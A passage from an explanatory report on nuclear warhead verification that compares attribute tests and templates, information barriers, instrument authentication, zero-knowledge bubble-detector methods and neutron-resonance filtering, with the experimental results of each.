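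Even without a trusted reference item, templates can show that the items in a group are identical, or that a container's contents have not changed, as Yan and Glaser note in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015). Sandia also intended TRIS for checking that contents have not changed. But a gamma-ray template cannot distinguish between two warheads of the same design, so the host could swap one for the other without changing the result. Inspectors would still need tags and seals to tell them apart.

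### The host's problem

An attribute instrument can erase its readings after each test, but a template has to last as long as inspectors keep checking that type of warhead, which could be many years. The American laboratories warned that keeping templates that long would increase the risk of an accidental leak. The host has to protect the readings during measurement, storage and every later comparison.

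A template also becomes less accurate with age. Americium builds up in a warhead's plutonium and changes the gamma rays it emits, so the warhead may no longer match a template made from it years earlier. The host and inspectors can correct for age, accept larger differences or make a new template, but a new template would require them to establish again that the reference item is genuine.

The host's secrecy also makes it harder for inspectors to trust the template. TRIS signs the template as a whole, so the host cannot show inspectors part of it. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing the template's numbers on punched cards instead. A mask over a card would reveal selected features, such as the total count in one energy group, and cover the rest. Inspectors could then check that the template was at least physically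 plausible for a warhead, and the host could reveal more as confidence grew. The host would first have to decide that each number it revealed was safe to disclose.

It might be possible to keep the template for only a few days. With NWIS, inspectors could measure a warhead as it entered a dismantlement plant, compare that reading with one taken from its parts when they came out, and then destroy the data. Another option is to use sound, heat or electromagnetic signals that contain no design secrets. The National Research Council notes that these have received less attention, probably because experts think they would be easier to imitate. Researchers have also proposed comparing two objects without recording the secret.

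### Attributes or templates?

The choice depends on what inspectors need to establish and what the host is willing to store.

| | Attribute test | Template comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to hoaxes | Weaker: any object with the agreed properties passes | Stronger, but only if the reference item is genuine |
| Secrets stored between inspections | None | At least one template for each type |
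| Agreement needed beforehand | Which properties to measure and a public threshold for each | How to choose the reference item, store the template and decide whether two readings match |
| Differences between genuine items | A wide range can cover several designs | Small differences within one type; other designs need their own templates |
| What a pass means | The object has certain properties | The object matches a particular type |

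Kane and colleagues argue that templates give more assurance because the computer can compare details too secret to negotiate over. It could, for instance, compare gamma-ray readings taken at several points along a warhead. To pass, a fake warhead would then need the right materials in the right places, as well as emit gamma rays of the right energies.

The National Research Council also prefers templates for complete weapons, but finds attributes more suitable for plutonium pits, which have more in common with one another. Yan and Glaser describe a broad consensus that templates suit a treaty under which inspectors measure many items of the same type, while attributes suit one that covers a mix of types with similar features.

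American research moved towards attribute tests in the 1990s. According to Yan and Glaser, the two main reasons were the need to agree on checks for plutonium going to the Mayak store and unresolved concerns about the secrecy of templates. An attribute test is easier to start with because the host does not have to supply a trusted warhead or keep a secret record of it. Work on templates has continued, however. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of TRIS with modern electronics and parts that are easier to inspect.

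The two methods also work well together. If a treaty required dismantling deployed missile warheads, inspectors could take several from missiles, test them for attributes, and use them to make a template for the rest. Cheating would be much harder than with an attribute test alone. The combination would help less with tactical warheads that have been in depots for decades. Every container might match the template, but inspectors would still have little evidence, beyond the attributes, that the first one held a weapon.

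## Why should either side trust the measuring instrument?

In an attribute test or a template comparison, inspectors accept an object as a warhead because a light on a box turns green. The host worries that the box might leak secrets. If the inspectors built it, they could have hidden a memory chip in it to store readings and recover them later. The inspectors worry that the box might show green for a fake warhead. If the host built it, the host could have hidden a switch in it that makes any object pass.

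Either side could ease its own worry by examining the instrument thoroughly. It would then want to keep the other side away, because anyone who handles the instrument in private can alter it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, Los Alamos, 2012) sums up the problem as "Who gets it last?" Traditionally, each side would build its own equipment and control it until the measurement, but they cannot both be the last to have it.

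After the measurement, the instrument may still contain secret readings, so the host will not want to let it leave. If it stays, the inspectors cannot take apart the machine whose result they have just accepted.

### The parts of an information barrier

*Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) reproduces Wolford and White's 2000 design for a gamma-ray instrument, which shows what an information barrier consists of in practice.

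Gamma rays from the warhead pass through a tungsten iris, which opens or closes to let a suitable number reach the detector. Inspectors do not know how wide the opening is, so they cannot work out the strength of the source from the count rate. A simple computer, with most of its components on a single circuit board, analyses the detector's signals. Grounded metal enclosures around the electronics block stray electromagnetic signals that someone outside could otherwise pick up. A "security watchdog" reacts to threats to the data, such as someone opening an enclosure. The result leaves through a one-way link, for example an optical fibre, and appears on a simple display.

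Procedures matter as much as hardware. In a 2009 exercise with Britain, for example, Norwegian hosts took away inspectors' phones and watches, and the hosts' staff made all the measurements while the inspectors looked on. In *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues describe a practical barrier as layers of hardware, software and procedure, arranged so that no single failure exposes a secret. They add that hiding the readings also hides the evidence inspectors would normally use to check a result.

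### What a green light can give away

Even a barrier that works exactly as intended may reveal something. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, express the ideal as:

p(X | Y) = p(X)

Here X is the secret and Y is the displayed result. The equation means that inspectors learn nothing about the secret from the result. This requires the result to be statistically independent of the secret, which is hard to achieve when the secret is part of what makes the object genuine.

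A simulated example shows how a display limited to "valid" or "invalid" can still leak secret information. A genuine item contains caesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which one. The instrument counts gamma rays in one energy range and displays only the verdict. Inspectors need one bit of information to know which isotope is present. With a wide range of acceptable counts, the display could give them nearly 0.8 bits.

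That figure is for the worst case, in which the inspectors' existing beliefs make the result as revealing as possible. Suppose they know the container holds either a genuine item with cobalt or a particular hoax with yttrium. If the display reads "valid", they can infer that the isotope is cobalt. Narrowing the acceptable range of counts reduced the leak to very little and still gave the inspectors useful evidence, though it would also make the instrument reject more genuine items. A second design, which accepted two separate ranges, leaked a lot of information at every setting.

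A host could use such calculations to compare barriers before agreeing to one, but specialists have no standard measure for this. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, complain that the field has no equivalent of the "miles per gallon" figure car buyers use.

### Certification and authentication

Certification assures the host that the instrument is safe to use near a warhead and leaks no secrets, while authentication assures the inspectors that its results are true. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) divides authentication into three questions: whether the system was built as designed, whether it works as designed, and whether it has hidden features that would let it pass something inconsistent with the host's declaration.

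Inspectors can answer the second question fairly well by measuring known radioactive sources and checking whether the right lights come on. The third is much harder, because a hidden feature might change the result only under conditions that nobody tested. Researchers are working on more thorough tests. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 preprint by Li, Vavrek and Peisert on detecting tampering by comparing how different gamma-ray detectors respond to the same tests. This comparison is less useful if the host has altered all the detectors in the same way.

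According to MacArthur and colleagues, the host wants complete confidence in certification, while inspectors settle for "appropriate" confidence in authentication. Either side can veto a design, which makes this less unfair to the inspectors. Both want simple, modular equipment with full documentation, and neither wants a sealed "black box" from the other side. But the host wants an instrument that reveals nothing if it breaks and holds no secrets when switched off, while inspectors want to know whether anyone opened it while it was in the host's building.

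### Why nobody can fully inspect a modern chip

Most information barriers have used ordinary computer parts. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) lists the electronics in earlier prototypes. The American system that measured six attributes had five computers, four to collect data from the detectors and one to combine it. Its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Other prototypes contained field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose internal circuits users can reconfigure, or commercial parts whose makers kept the software secret.

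To authenticate such a system completely, inspectors would have to show that its chips contained no extra circuits and its software no extra instructions. A processor from the early 1990s has millions of transistors, and a recent one has billions. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that features on the chips in an information barrier are likely to be about 50 nanometres across, much too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Cutting a chip open may reveal more, but it destroys the chip and provides no direct evidence about the one used in the instrument. Data-centre operators and inspectors would face the same problem with far larger chips.

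Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that satisfied both sides. A successful one would have to be safe enough for a host to use on classified items and give inspectors high confidence in the result, which might require letting them examine the instrument afterwards. The Los Alamos demonstration in 2000 met only the first condition, because the Americans had built the instrument.

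### Designing the instrument together

Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway tried to build trust by designing an instrument together. Each country then built its own prototype. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a lightweight, battery-powered system made from commercially available parts, with a germanium detector connected to an electronic unit. The unit compared the detected gamma-ray energies with those of the declared material, showed a green or red light, and then immediately deleted the data.

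The designers made the instrument modular so that inspectors could check parts of it without the host giving up control. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module with a spare and let them take the original away to examine. After the measurement, they could check every module except the most important one, which had processed the data and might have exposed the host's secrets.

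Both prototypes worked when used on the mock bomb in the 2009 exercise, but the exercise did not test whether inspectors could authenticate them. The host supplied all the equipment for use in the secure area, and the two teams assumed the checks had taken place.

The partners later built a version for plutonium around an 8-bit microcontroller, a small and slow processor by modern standards, and published the circuit diagrams and software. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) describes how Norwegian researchers have since tried its method on used reactor fuel. Publishing a design lets outside experts look for mistakes in it. With a joint design, inspectors also know what every part is supposed to do, so an unexplained component would stand out. But they still have to establish that the particular box beside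 the warhead follows the design, including the inside of its microcontroller.

### An Apple IIe as a warhead detector

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the chip easier to trust by using an old one. Their instrument, IBX II, runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors. The chip's features are about 8 microns across, some 160 times larger than those of a 50-nanometre chip. Hobbyists have photographed it, drawn its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that there may be no microprocessor better understood at this level.

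There are two reasons to trust a 1970s home-computer chip in a warhead detector. The chip is so slow and simple that hiding an exploitable function in the system would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that its designers built in a flaw to defeat a detector that nobody had yet designed.

IBX II makes template comparisons much as TRIS does, with a sodium iodide detector, 12 broad energy groups and a chi-square test. An added circuit card converts the detector's signals into numbers that the computer can sort. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. The designers expect 2,000 gamma rays a second at one metre, and at that rate collecting the 262,144 counts for a measurement takes just over two minutes.

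In the main test, the reference item was a cobalt-60 source, and the false item was the same source with a weak caesium-137 source behind it. The team measured each item 150 times, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. This showed that an instrument with a 1-megahertz processor can detect a small difference between radioactive sources. The team did not test the instrument on uranium, plutonium, or an object designed to imitate the reference item.

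Even a computer built with old chips needs checking. A company still makes the 6502, so inspectors would have to establish that the chip was made decades ago or that its circuit matched the known design. Kütt and Glaser planned to study ways of doing both, including high-resolution X-ray microscopy. The added cards also need checking. One contains a modern high-voltage supply, which the designers think they could easily replace with simpler parts. As Kowitt and colleagues point out, an old computer still runs software, which both sides would have to check and keep unchanged.

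### A barrier with no computer

Kowitt and colleagues' instrument has no processor or software. It uses about 500 separate electrical components, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each large enough to handle. Either side could X-ray them, cut some open, or test them on a bench against the published circuit diagram. Many are ordinary types that are easy to buy.

The instrument uses neutrons to compare an object with a reference item. A generator fires short pulses of neutrons through the object towards a detector 2 metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time of each neutron gives its energy. Every isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, called resonances. Uranium-235 has one at 8.8 electronvolts, so if an object contains a lot of it, fewer neutrons arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse.

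A full record of arrival times would reveal too much about a warhead. The circuit therefore counts neutrons only during a short window that the two sides have agreed on in advance:

1. After each pulse, a capacitor begins to charge at a steady rate, so its voltage shows how much time has passed.
2. One component opens the window when the voltage reaches a chosen level, and another closes it at a higher level.
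3. Outside the window, a transistor diverts the detector's signal to ground, and nothing reaches the counter.
4. Inside the window, the circuit amplifies the signal and counts only pulses of the size that neutrons produce.
5. A row of lights displays the total in binary.

The raw signal, from which someone might reconstruct the full record, passes through only 15 components in the amplifier. The rest of the circuit handles timing signals and pulses from inside the window, so the host can concentrate its certification on those 15 components. The counts might still reveal something about the warhead, so the host also disguises them by putting a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam.

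The team tested the instrument at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A thin foil of uranium enriched to 91.7 percent served as the genuine item, and a plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, served as the hoax. For each, they counted neutrons between 54 and 58 microseconds, around the uranium-235 resonance, and between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither form of uranium has a resonance. They divided the first count rate by the second. Without the second window, a host might pass the test by replacing the uranium-235 with a material that absorbs neutrons of all energies.

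The ratio was 0.372 (standard error 0.008) for the enriched uranium and 0.482 (standard error 0.016) for the depleted uranium. The difference of 0.110 has a standard error of √(0.008² + 0.016²), or about 0.018, so the two results are about six standard errors apart. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a billion comparisons. A conventional digital system gave similar ratios of 0.362 and 0.489.

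This is strong evidence that the circuit works, but the two objects were about as different in enrichment as they could be. A hoax with enough uranium-235 to give a ratio halfway between theirs would differ from the genuine item by only about three standard errors, and the inspectors would probably want a longer measurement. The test objects were also flat and simple, while a warhead component would produce a more complicated pattern. The team had no plutonium to measure and did not test a geometric hoax, in which the host uses the right materials in the wrong shape.

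The neutron generator was also unstable. Count rates for the same arrangement varied by more than 15 percent in a single day, so the main result uses only the two days when the generator was stable. Because the circuit measures one window at a time, a change in the generator's output between the two measurements distorts their ratio. The team suggests that a later version could measure several windows at once, which should reduce this error and save time. In a real inspection, the two sides would need to agree beforehand on when to discard a measurement, or the host could blame the generator for any result it disliked.

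Kowitt and colleagues also say that they have not defined a certification protocol. Such a protocol would have to settle where the parts come from, how many the two sides destroy for testing, and how often they repeat the checks. Someone could still tamper with a simple component during manufacture or delivery. The 500 parts don't include the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron generator, which also need checking. The design is less flexible than a computer because changing what it measures means adjusting or rebuilding the circuit by hand.

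### Choosing copies at random

Both sides can learn more about an instrument by destroying copies of it. MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure in which the two sides design the instrument together and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take at least one other home, where they have the time and equipment to take it apart. They never need to examine the copy that measured the warhead, so the host's secrets stay protected.

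The host does not know which copy the inspectors will use, so it cannot tamper with just that one. Suppose it supplies ten copies and tampers with five. The inspectors have a 5 in 10 chance of using a tampered copy, and then a 5 in 9 chance of taking home a good one, so the host cheats undetected 28 percent of the time. If the inspectors take home all nine remaining copies, the host can succeed only if it tampers with a single copy and they choose that one for the measurement, which happens 10 percent of the time.

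The method works only if the copies remain identical after the inspectors choose. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this is hard to ensure when the measuring copy is a large machine deep inside the host's country. They suggest building instruments from modules small enough for inspectors to take home easily, but not so small that people lose track of them.

Engel and Danagoulian describe the reverse arrangement, which Kowitt and colleagues recommend for the analogue barrier. The inspectors supply n copies. The host takes apart n − 2 of them, chosen at random, and the two sides use the last two interchangeably. The host now worries about tampering, because dishonest inspectors might have hidden something in the copies to collect secrets.

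Suppose the inspectors have tampered with exactly two copies. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs that the host could leave intact, all equally likely, and only one consists of the two tampered copies. The chance that the host leaves exactly that pair is therefore:

p = 1 / [n(n − 1)/2] = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies, this is 1 in 45, or 2.2 percent. Kowitt and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit on the chance of undetected tampering, but it applies only if the inspectors tamper with two copies. If they tamper with one, the chance that it is among the two the host leaves intact, and so goes undetected, is 2/n, or 20 percent with ten copies. One tampered instrument may be enough to steal a secret, so the host should plan for the higher figure.

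| Copies supplied | Two tampered copies both survive | One tampered copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 2% |

The inspectors would have to supply about 90 copies to reduce the risk from a single tampered copy to 2.2 percent. That might be affordable for a circuit board made of common parts, but hardly for a neutron generator or a germanium detector.

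These figures also assume that the host always finds the tampering when it takes a copy apart. If each examination had only a one in ten chance of finding it, and the chances were independent, inspectors could tamper with all ten copies and escape detection in all eight examinations 43 percent of the time (0.9^8). If the alteration were too small for the host's equipment to detect, destroying more copies would not help. Random selection therefore protects much better against tampering with large, simple components than with modern chips.

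## Can two objects be compared without recording the secret?

With an information barrier, both sides have to trust the electronics that hold the secret readings. Physicists at Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried to avoid this by designing measurements in which no instrument records the secret. Inspectors could then look at the raw data. Like template matching, these methods compare a warhead with a reference item, but the inspectors never get a readable measurement of either.

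### Proving without showing

The Warhead Passport uses zero-knowledge proofs for records, and the Princeton method applies the same idea to physical objects. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) explains such proofs with a ring-shaped tunnel. The entrance path splits into left and right branches, which meet at a locked door deep inside. A woman wants to convince a friend that she knows the door's code without revealing it. She takes either branch while he waits outside. He then comes to the fork and calls out the branch she must return by.

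If she knows the code, she can always do as he asks. If she does not, she can only come back the way she went in, so she has a one in two chance of satisfying him. Without the code, her chance of satisfying him in all of 16 rounds is 1 in 2^16, or 1 in 65,536.

The friend learns nothing about the code because he sees only a woman walking out of the branch he named. He could have staged the same scene with someone who did not know the code, if they had agreed on the branches beforehand. Cryptographers define zero knowledge similarly, by requiring that the observer could have produced everything he sees without the secret.

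### A flat total

According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, zero-knowledge proofs reached arms control after the computer scientist David Dobkin told Alexander Glaser about them at a faculty lunch. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) then worked out how to apply them to a warhead.

The method depends on a bubble detector, a glass tube of gel that contains thousands of tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can burst into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel until someone compresses it, so the tube adds up the neutrons it receives, whenever they arrived. It has no electronics for either side to bug.

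In an inspection, a neutron source stands on one side of the warhead and an array of bubble detectors on the other. This setup alone would produce a picture of the warhead's interior, because thick or dense parts let fewer neutrons through. To prevent this, the host privately exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, giving each one a preload of just enough bubbles to bring a genuine warhead's signal up to a fixed total.

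Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would collect if nothing stood in the beam. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 400 bubbles, so the host preloads that detector with 600. At another position, the neutrons might make 700 bubbles, so the host preloads 300. After the measurement, every detector has about 1,000 bubbles, and the image is uniform.

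A fake that gives 460 bubbles at the first position brings the total there to 1,060 instead of the expected 1,000. Random counts like these have a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number, here √1,000, or about 32. The excess of 60 is 1.9 standard deviations, and a genuine item would be that far from 1,000 about 6 percent of the time. If ten detectors each show an excess of 60, their combined count is 10,600 instead of 10,000. The standard deviation of the combined count is √10,000, or 100, so the combined excess of 600 is 6 standard deviations. A genuine item would be that far off about twice in a billion tests.

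The host also has to worry about the random scatter around the total. If it could put exactly 600 bubbles in a detector every time, only the warhead's 400 would vary, with a standard deviation of 20. An inspector who saw many totals scattered by 20 instead of 32 could work out the 400. In practice, the preload also comes from a neutron source, so it varies at random too. Both numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent random events, and the sum of two independent Poisson numbers is another Poisson number:

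Poisson(600) + Poisson(400) = Poisson(1,000)

Poisson(300) + Poisson(700) = Poisson(1,000)

The average and the scatter are therefore the same no matter how the total is divided. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) points out that an inspector could have generated such numbers before the inspection, so she learns nothing from them.

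### Why the inspector chooses the pairing

A dishonest host could try to match the preload to a fake. For example, a preload of 540 and a fake that gives 460 also add up to 1,000. To prevent this, the host has to supply two preloaded sets of detectors that it claims are equivalent, and the inspector decides at random which set to use for the reference item and which for the item under inspection.

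| | Genuine reference item (400) | Fake (460) |
|---|---|---|
| Preload made for a genuine item (600) | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Preload made for the fake (540) | 940 | 1,000 |

If the inspector chooses the pairing the host hoped for, both totals are 1,000 and the fake passes. The other pairing makes both totals wrong. The host has one chance in two, as in the tunnel, and must supply new preloads for each further round. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. If the test never missed a mismatch, confidence would be 97 percent after five rounds. If it missed one mismatch in ten, the host would have a 55 percent chance of passing each round and about a 5 percent chance of passing all five.

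The host might instead compromise and preload both sets with 570. The totals would then be 970 for the reference item and 1,030 for the fake, whichever way the inspector paired them. Each total is only about one standard deviation from 1,000, but over ten detectors the gap from 1,000 grows to 3 standard deviations, and further rounds would widen it.

Inspectors can also test several items at once. Suppose there are n items, including the reference item, and the host slips in s fakes with s preloads to match. A random assignment puts all the special preloads with the fakes with probability 1/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. The host does best if only one item is fake or if all but the reference item are, because the probability is then 1/n. If β is the chance that the test misses a mismatch, the host escapes with a probability of at most:

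1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten items and β of 10 percent, this is 19 percent, which Philippe and colleagues suggest may already be enough to deter cheating. But the risk is the same for nine fakes as for one, so a host willing to take it would presumably present nine. Inspectors checking a large dismantlement programme would therefore probably want more than one round.

Cheating can also reveal the host's secrets. If the total is 1,060, the inspector learns that the item let through 60 more neutron counts than the preload allowed for, and the pattern across the array may show where the two objects differ. An honest host could reveal information in the same way by preparing a preload badly or placing a warhead slightly off its mark, because the zero-knowledge guarantee holds only if the host follows the procedure correctly.

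### Steel and aluminium cubes

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues then tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using 2-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. They arranged the cubes in a pattern under an aluminium hood, fired 14-million-electronvolt neutrons at them, and recorded the result with a row of seven bubble detectors about 110 centimetres from the source.

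They first measured the reference pattern ten times and calculated the preloads from the results. They then tested an identical pattern and four fakes. Bubbles hide one another in photographs when there are too many, so the team exposed the detectors ten times, to about 120 bubbles each time, and added up the counts. The target for each detector was 1,191. To compare the seven totals with the target, the team calculated a score:

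T = Σ (N − N_max)² / (2N_max + N_ref)

Here N is a detector's total, N_max is the target, and N_ref is the reference pattern's count at that position. A genuine item should score about 7, one for each detector.

| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score as high |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
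| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method passed the genuine pattern and easily exposed three of the fakes. Inspectors who rejected anything with a probability below 5 percent would also have caught the last fake, but they would reject one genuine item in 20. With a threshold of 1 percent, they would have accepted the fake. Philippe and colleagues recommend repeated tests for differences this small. With four times as many bubbles and equally careful calibration, the same fake should score around 50, which would leave little doubt.

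The experiment also came close to zero knowledge but did not quite reach it. Ideally, the variance of the totals (the square of their standard deviation) would equal the target, 1,191. The team predicted 2,964 and measured 2,646. Part of the excess came from calibrating the detectors. Random error in the team's own measurements of the reference pattern accounted for about 580 of the predicted figure. The same error would be in every preload, so an inspector who checked many genuine items could average out the other noise and detect it. The host can make this error as small as it likes by measuring the reference pattern more times before the inspection. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) discuss separate definitions of perfect and statistical zero knowledge for inspections. Statistical zero knowledge, which a real instrument can hardly improve on, allows a tiny difference between what inspectors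 see and what they could have generated alone.

A full inspection would be much more demanding. The experiment used one direction and one neutron energy, whereas under the proposal the inspector could choose any of several angles and energies on the day, with preloads ready for each. The team also had no uranium or plutonium to test. Engel and Danagoulian object that the method might miss a fake with the wrong isotopes, because fast neutrons behave similarly in different nuclei. A host could then pass off reactor-grade plutonium as weapon-grade. Philippe and colleagues suggest adding neutron energies at which the isotopes respond differently, but they did not test this.

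### Hiding the item behind a foil

Researchers at MIT started from measurements that distinguish isotopes well and looked for a way to disguise the results. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) proposed disguising them by placing hidden material in the beam, an approach known as physical cryptography.

The method uses nuclear resonance fluorescence. The nuclei of each isotope absorb gamma rays at energies specific to that isotope, then emit gamma rays of their own. A beam of gamma rays passes through the warhead and then strikes a foil that contains the same isotopes, in amounts known only to the host. The warhead absorbs some of the gamma rays at these energies, so fewer reach the foil and its signal is weaker. Inspectors record only the foil's signal. If it is weak, they cannot tell whether the warhead contains a lot of the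 isotope or the foil contains little. They can still compare two warheads by using the same foil for both.

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested this at an MIT accelerator (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). Engel and Danagoulian say the method is highly sensitive to isotopes, but that its equipment is complex and may be impractical for inspections.

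They turned instead to neutron resonances, which the analogue information barrier also uses. A pulsed beam passes through the item and an "encrypting filter", a stack of plates that the host prepares in secret, and a detector records how many neutrons arrive at each energy. For a single material, the fraction that gets through is roughly:

T = e^(−μ(x + y))

Here x is the thickness of the item along the beam, y is the thickness of the filter, and μ describes how strongly the material absorbs neutrons of that energy. Inspectors can calculate the sum x + y, but not x alone.

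The inspection begins with the reference item and the filter in the beam. The host then replaces the reference item with the candidate, leaves the filter in place, and repeats the measurement. If the two spectra match, the two sides turn both items to a randomly chosen angle and compare them again. The host supplies a new filter for each angle, because if it reused the same one, inspectors could subtract one angle's result from another's to cancel out the filter and learn something about the item's shape.

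### Molybdenum, tungsten and a false shape

Engel and Danagoulian had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum and tungsten to represent two of its isotopes. Their reference item, a cylinder 3 centimetres long, was 90 percent molybdenum and 10 percent tungsten by length to imitate weapon-grade plutonium. They tested it at an accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, using a 15-metre flight path. Each measurement took about five minutes.

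| Candidate | Angle | Chance that identical items would differ as much | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half molybdenum, half tungsten | 0° | Effectively zero | Rejected |
| 10% molybdenum, 90% tungsten | 0° | Effectively zero | Rejected |
| Right materials, box instead of cylinder | 0° | 42% | Accepted |
| The same box | 45° and 90° | Effectively zero | Rejected |
| Identical cylinder | 0°, 45° and 90° | 94%, 98% and 58% | Accepted |

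The researchers designed the box to look the same as the cylinder from the front. The test rejected it at the other two angles, which shows why the host must not know the angles in advance. These results are good evidence that the comparison works on simple objects, though the fakes with the wrong materials were very different from the reference item. A simulation suggested that five minutes would also be enough to detect reactor-grade plutonium, or a change of about 2 millimetres in a plutonium pit. Detecting a change 20 times smaller, 0.1 millimetres, would require about 400 times as many neutrons, because the random error shrinks only with the square root of the count.

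Engel and Danagoulian also tested secrecy only in simulations. They modelled a Soviet warhead from a published estimate, with a hollow pit of about 3.4 kilograms, and added a filter containing 1.8 kilograms of plutonium. The beam would pass through 0.86 centimetres of plutonium in the pit and 6 centimetres in the filter. An inspector who measured the total of 6.86 centimetres could conclude only that the pit's mass was between zero and 45 kilograms. Since a bare plutonium sphere of about 10 kilograms is enough for a chain reaction, the inspector would have learned nothing useful about the mass.

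The same example shows how information can still leak. A solid 3.4-kilogram ball of plutonium would be about 7.6 centimetres across, more than the total the inspector measured. If the inspector knew or guessed the mass, she could conclude that the pit was hollow. The host could prevent this with a slightly thicker filter, but only if it anticipated the problem. An unexpected element in the pit would also show up at its own resonance energies, so the host might have to put samples of many elements in the filter to hide which ones the weapon contained.

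Engel and Danagoulian say their method is not a zero-knowledge proof. They aim to protect "most useful information, but not necessarily all information". In the Princeton scheme, an honest host's result is the same flat total whatever the design. With Engel and Danagoulian's filter, the inspector learns the combined amount of material in the item and the filter, which limits what the item could contain. The host must judge whether those limits are wide enough to be harmless.

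The method also needs a bare pit. The neutrons it uses are so slow that the explosive in an assembled warhead would reduce the beam by a factor of about 1,000. The host would therefore have to take the warhead apart first, and inspectors would need an unbroken chain of custody from the warhead to the pit.

### From an accelerator to a portable instrument

Inspectors could not take a 15-metre beam line to a dismantlement plant. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a commercial neutron generator and a 2-metre flight path, which the team built and tested on real nuclear material. A shorter path makes neutron energies harder to tell apart because the differences in arrival time are smaller, so the team shortened the generator's pulses to a standard deviation well under a microsecond.

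They measured depleted uranium, a 103-gram foil of highly enriched uranium, and a sample of reactor-grade plutonium. Each test took two hours, half with the sample in the beam and half without. For the foil, they calculated a uranium-235 content of 94.6 percent, with an uncertainty of 4.8 points. The true figure was 93.2 percent. But they underestimated the total mass of uranium by about 25 percent. For the plutonium, they calculated a plutonium-240 content of 23.0 percent, with an uncertainty of 1.4 points. The true figure was 18.5 percent, an error of more than three times the stated uncertainty, but the result still clearly showed that the plutonium was not weapon-grade.

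Errors like these matter less when inspectors compare two items than when they measure one, because many of the errors would affect both items equally. For example, the plastic around the uranium distorted its spectrum, but identical plastic around a reference item would distort that item's spectrum in the same way. Zalavadia and colleagues did not test this. They recorded full spectra openly, without a filter, so their results show that a portable instrument can recognise weapon materials, but not that it can do so without revealing secrets.

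Kowitt and colleagues later added a foil made of uranium strips enriched to 19.8 percent to a similar 2-metre system when they tested their analogue information barrier. If either the circuit or the foil failed, the other would still give the host some protection. Without the circuit, though, the foil would have to disguise a full spectrum, as in the 2019 experiment.

Thick items are harder to compare. At the centre of a strong resonance, a thick plate absorbs nearly all the neutrons, so adding more material barely changes the count. Kowitt and colleagues suggest measuring several narrow windows across the resonance instead, because more neutrons get through at its edges and the count there still changes with thickness. They showed on a tungsten plate that their circuit could trace the shape of a resonance, using 40-minute measurements. This method takes longer because each window needs its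 own measurement.

### A Chinese proposal without a reference item

All these methods need a reference item. Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose replacing it with a neural network, a program that learns to classify examples.

In this design, a weak neutron source triggers fission in the warhead's uranium. The resulting neutrons pass through a plastic plate with 400 holes. The host has filled 60 percent of the holes with plastic rods, in a random pattern that the inspectors do not know. The plate scatters the neutrons before they reach an array of 1,024 bubble detectors, so the readings no longer show the warhead's shape. The network uses the readings to classify the object as genuine or fake. The two sides would train it together on simulated warheads and fakes, using data the host had declared, and then repeat the measurement with different rod patterns.

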